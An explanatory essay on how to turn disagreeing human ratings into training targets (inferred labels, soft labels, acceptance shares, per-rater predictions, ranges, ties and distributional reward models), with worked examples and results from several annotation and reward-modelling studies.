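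Ratings of expert advice often need to be split into separate questions, because a single overall score mixes questions that have one answer with questions that may not. Whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum has one answer, so a noise model suits disagreement about it. There may be no single answer to how directly a chatbot should speak to someone in distress, at least until there is evidence about outcomes.

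For helpfulness, style and offensiveness, it is hard to defend the view that each item has one true label and disagreement is noise around it. Ratings are still noisy, because people misclick, get tired and change their minds about close comparisons. A more plausible model has each rater's choices vary around that rater's own view, with error measured by asking the same person again. Language inference lies between these tasks and tasks with one right answer, since the VariErr annotators withdrew some of their labels as mistakes but still defended more than one label for many items.

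## What to train on when one hidden label does not fit

When a task allows more than one defensible label, the developer has to decide what the model should learn to predict. The same ratings can produce several training targets. The table shows five for the two medical answers. Lists of numbers give the values for accurate, partly accurate and inaccurate, in that order. On the 0–2 scale, an inaccurate answer scores 0 and an accurate one scores 2.

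| Target | Item 1 | Item 2 | Question the model learns to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inferred label | partly | inaccurate | Which grade is correct? |
| Soft label | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | How would raters' votes divide? |
| Acceptance shares | 33%, 100%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 67% | How many raters would accept each grade? |
| One prediction per rater | {accurate, partly}, {partly}, {partly, inaccurate} | {accurate}, {inaccurate}, {partly, inaccurate} | What would this rater tick? |
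| Score closest to the raters' ranges | 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | Where on the scale do raters place the answer? |

"Partly" is the top label on item 1 whichever target the developer chooses. On item 2, the inferred label omits rater 1's judgment that the answer was accurate, while the soft label, the acceptance shares and the separate predictions all keep it.

### One inferred label

If k is the inferred label and p_k is the probability the model gives it, the loss is −log p_k. Training on this label assumes that each item has one true label and that all raters share a common standard. A developer can preserve some uncertainty by training on the inferred probability of each label instead of only the most likely label.

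*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses such probabilities to rank AI systems. It fits the Dawid–Skene model with three levels of correctness, then calculates each output's expected credit, where correct is worth 1, partly correct 0.5 and incorrect 0. A system's score is the average credit of its outputs. Suppose the model gives item 2 a probability of 0.2 of being accurate, 0.2 of being partly accurate and 0.6 of being inaccurate. The item's credit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, whereas it would be 0 if the item were given the single label "inaccurate".

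They then tested how much the rankings changed when they used only some of the raters. On MT-Bench, 65 raters compared six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of replies. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank was 0.259 under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene labels and 0.197 under expected credit. The three methods gave the same order when all the raters were included. On two other datasets, each with only two systems to rank, no method's ranking changed. On a medical dataset with just 78 ratings, expected credit was the least stable.

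A stable ranking can still be wrong, for example if the raters share a bias. In most simulations, Dawid–Skene labels came closer to the known true scores than expected credit did. The MT-Bench ranking also depended on how the researchers converted preferences into correctness. They counted a win as correct and a tie as partly correct. When they counted ties as wins instead, the top two chatbots swapped places.

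### Soft labels

A soft label is a probability distribution over labels, used as the training target in place of one label. Here each rater has one vote, split evenly among the ticked grades. If s_k is label k's share of the votes, then

loss = −(sum of s_k × log p_k over all labels k)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the vote shares. With votes split this way, it equals the mean over raters of the averaging loss from partial-label learning. Averaging is a poor way to find one hidden label because the classifier also learns the distractors. But if both ticked labels are defensible, the model should learn both.

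Soft labels drop the assumption that each item has one true label, but they still give every rater equal weight. Like forced choices, they also fail to distinguish one rater's doubt from disagreement between raters. For example, "accurate" and "inaccurate" get 0.5 each whether every rater ticks both or half the raters tick only "accurate" and the other half tick only "inaccurate".

A soft label also doesn't show how many people voted. Three votes out of five and 300 out of 500 both give 0.6, though the estimate from 500 votes is much more reliable. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe a label that can represent this difference because it is itself a distribution over possible probabilities. They note that people are not equipped to give such labels directly.

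*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that merging votes into one label makes a model overconfident on ambiguous items. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested soft labels, which keep the share of votes for each class, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with many human votes each. Compared with majority vote, soft labels raised accuracy only from 85.7% to 86.9%, but they reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 7 percentage points to 2. When the researchers shuffled the soft labels among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, so the benefit depends on matching each photograph with its own votes.

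Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also prove that training on one randomly drawn vote per item, with a new draw for each pass through the data, has the same expected loss as training on soft labels. In practice, random draws worked slightly better than soft labels when each item had few votes. With five votes per photograph, the loss against the full human vote shares was 0.56 for random draws and 0.59 for soft labels, averaged over five runs.

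Soft labels seem to help more when the items are more ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels raised accuracy over majority labels by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on deliberately ambiguous images of digits, and by less on ordinary ones.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings on a five-point scale for 1,761 chatbot replies, with about three raters per reply. They trained seven language models on five versions of these ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' replies.

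| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The amount of data explains some of these differences. Raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, so requiring agreement left very little to train on. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply. But averaging also leaves one rating per reply, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all, which suggests that majority voting lost useful information. The experiment measured how much toxicity fell, not how well the models reflected the raters' range of views.

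### Acceptance shares

To predict acceptance shares, the model gives each option k its own probability q_k, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. If a_k is the share of raters who accept option k, then

loss = −(sum of a_k × log q_k + (1 − a_k) × log(1 − q_k) over all options k)

This model does not assume that only one label can apply. In the earlier example of 100 jokes, the raters accepted "toxic" every time and "not toxic" 60% of the time, and the model can predict both figures. It can also distinguish raters who are each unsure from raters who disagree. If all raters tick both "accurate" and "inaccurate", each label gets a share of 100%, whereas if half tick only "accurate" and half tick only "inaccurate", each gets 50%.

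The shares do not show which options the same person accepts. Item 2 would have the same shares if its raters had ticked {accurate, inaccurate}, {inaccurate} and {partly}. Every rater still has equal weight, and a careless tick counts as much as a considered one.

Developers who switch from soft labels to acceptance shares cannot simply keep the same threshold. Suppose a health website withholds an answer when the figure for "inaccurate" is above 25%. It would publish item 1 using the soft label, where the figure is 17%, but withhold it using the acceptance share, where the figure is 33%.

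### A prediction for each rater or group

A per-rater model takes both the item and the rater's identity as inputs. If rater r gave item x the label y_r,

loss = −(sum of log P(y_r | x, r) over all raters r)

For raters who tick several options, the loss for acceptance shares can be applied to each rater separately. This target does not assume that raters share a standard, because "partly" may mean something different to each person. It still assumes that each rater is consistent enough to predict, and the model learns a rater's habitual mistakes along with their values.

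Such models have existed for several years. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), per-annotator models recovered minority views in 2022. In 2023, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein modelled the ratings of the group that a statement targets, because most raters may belong to other groups and misjudge the harm.

A developer who predicts each rater's label still needs a rule for whose judgement counts. In jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), the developer chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity classifications. On item 2, the three original raters would favour "inaccurate", but a jury with two people like rater 1 and one like rater 2 would choose "accurate".

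The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition compared soft labels with per-rater predictions on four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and language inference (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Of the fifteen teams that submitted predictions, the three best at predicting soft labels had predicted each rater's answer and then combined the answers. Modelling individuals can therefore help even when the developer only needs the overall distribution.

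Predicting individual raters' answers was hard when there were many raters. The irony dataset had 506, and the best system had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the inference data, which had only four annotators, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which most rating datasets lack.

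The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help a team that used a smaller model. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new person's ratings.

Group models need less data per person, but they hide disagreement within each group. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on women's and men's ratings, and the models trained on women's ratings produced replies with toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower. But agreement was low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, and women agreed with one another no more than men did, so a model trained on women's ratings averages over many different views.

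### Ranges and ties

On an ordered scale, a double tick can become a range. If a rater's range runs from l to u and the model predicts the score s, a simple loss is the distance from s to the range:

loss = max(0, l − s, s − u)

A score of 1 falls inside all three ranges for item 1, so the total loss is 0. On item 2, the ranges are 2 to 2, 0 to 0 and 0 to 1, and any score from 0 to 1 gives the lowest possible total loss of 2. The model therefore learns a low score for item 2, which doesn't show that one rater gave the top grade.

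Averaging the ends of the ranges would be misleading, because the width of the result reflects how much each rater hedged, not how far apart the raters were. Item 1 would get a range from 0.67 to 1.33, and item 2 would get a narrower one, from 0.67 to 1, although item 2's raters disagree more. Both methods assume that the grades lie on one scale, with "partly" halfway between the others.

Now suppose the two items are replies to the same question, and a developer wants to know which is better. Using the midpoint of each range, rater 1 scores item 2 higher, rater 2 scores item 1 higher and rater 3 scores them equally. Reward-model training often discards ties such as rater 3's. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead give each comparison a value Z, which is 1 if the rater prefers A, 0 if the rater prefers B and 0.5 for a tie. If P is the Bradley–Terry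 probability that a person prefers A,

loss = −Z × log P − (1 − Z) × log(1 − P)

Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. If a "slightly better" rating for A has Z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's.

The method assumes that the average of Z equals the share of the population that prefers A, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. The name comes from a competition in which 787 people guessed an ox's weight and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. To make the assumption more plausible, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the reply.

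Without that instruction, raters probably use "slightly better" to describe the strength of their own preference. If everyone slightly prefers A, the average of Z is 0.75, but 100% of people prefer A. The suggested wording fixes this by asking raters what other people prefer, but they may be poor at guessing that.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, finer feedback lowers a standard bound on how much a model can overfit. They then trained two small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons outside the training data.

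| Feedback | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preference probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. But a larger reward model generated all of these labels in a way that guaranteed that the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption held. The results therefore show what graded feedback could achieve under that assumption, but they don't test whether human ratings satisfy it.

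Another test kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, but with 50% it fell to 82.8%. Llama's accuracy showed no clear pattern as the share of ties went from 0% to 75%. Training only on ties failed completely, since a model can fit them by giving every reply the same score.

This loss has the same total for ten ties as for five votes for A and five for B, whatever the model predicts, so it cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. The Rao–Kupper model, an older method that Liu and colleagues reject as needlessly complicated, predicts ties separately. But it uses one setting for all comparisons, so it predicts the same chance of a tie for every pair of replies with equal scores, whether raters see no difference between them or disagree strongly.

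### Reward models that predict a distribution

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by having the reward model predict a mean and a variance for each reply's reward, so the difference between two rewards also has a distribution. They count a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong preference.

Suppose the average difference is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, and that 23% will strongly prefer A and another 23% will strongly prefer B. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares, which differs from the soft-label loss only by a constant.

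For HelpSteer2, where raters scored each reply separately, they also trained a model to predict the distribution of scores from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if the model predicts that both 1 and 5 are likely. The table compares these models with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The figures for detecting divided pairs are the probability that a model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than another pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

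| Reward model | Preference accuracy, MultiPref | Preference accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting divided pairs, MultiPref | Detecting divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on merged labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution of scores | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

Predicting a mean and variance doesn't reduce accuracy, but it still detects divided pairs poorly, and a large variance doesn't show why the ratings vary.

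Even a weak detector can help find problems in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues applied the score-distribution model to WildBench, which uses a language model as its judge, and read the 50 prompts with the most divisive replies. In 21 of them, some systems complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied.

### The case for a single label

A deployed system often has to make one decision, such as whether to show a medical answer. Xu and colleagues argue for preserving human label variation but accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable. They compare this to a court issuing one binding ruling while recording the dissenting opinions.

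*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that matching the distribution of ratings doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose 55% of raters would call an answer inaccurate, and a website withholds answers when that share is above 50%. A model that predicts 45% is closer to the true share than one that predicts 90%, but only the second correctly leads the website to withhold the answer. Training directly on "show" or "withhold" may work better if the website will never change its rule, but a model trained on the full distribution is more useful if the threshold may change.

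Some questions have a right answer. If 40% of raters overlook a dangerous drug interaction, a soft label teaches the model to give 40% of the probability to the wrong grade. An inferred label would be correct here because most raters noticed the interaction, but it would probably be wrong if most had overlooked it.

Keeping every disagreement between raters also keeps their mistakes. The VariErr annotators later rejected the reasons for 15% of their own labels, and a soft label built from their first answers would include all of those labels. Removing them before computing vote shares would preserve the disagreements that annotators still defend.

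When developers choose a target, the wording of the question and evidence about the raters' mistakes are better guides than the amount of disagreement, which is not enough on its own. Gruber and colleagues warn of a circular argument in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as legitimate.

### The data each target needs

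Many of these targets cannot be built from published datasets, because merging the ratings removes the necessary information. HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores, and its makers released the individual ratings later. Xu and colleagues want releasing individual ratings to become standard practice.

| Target | Data needed |
|---|---|
| One inferred label | Several raters per item, with identities and shared items if the method estimates each rater's errors |
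| Soft label | Many raters per item, chosen to represent the people whose views matter |
| Acceptance shares | Response sets, or forced choices plus a smaller sample with both formats |
| Prediction for each rater | Rater identities and many ratings from each person |
| Prediction for each group | Enough raters from each group and a record of who belongs to it |
| Ranges, ties and graded preferences | A form with these options and a clear definition of each one |
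| Distribution of rewards | Several unmerged ratings per reply or comparison |

The number of raters matters most for soft labels and acceptance shares. If half of all raters would call an answer inaccurate, an estimate of that share from three raters has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 raters. A model can partly compensate by learning from similar items, but checking its prediction for one item still takes many ratings of that item.

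Repeated ratings are useful for every target because they help separate unstable answers from lasting differences. Response sets add information that repeated ratings alone may miss, since a person who finds two grades equally reasonable might choose the same one both times.
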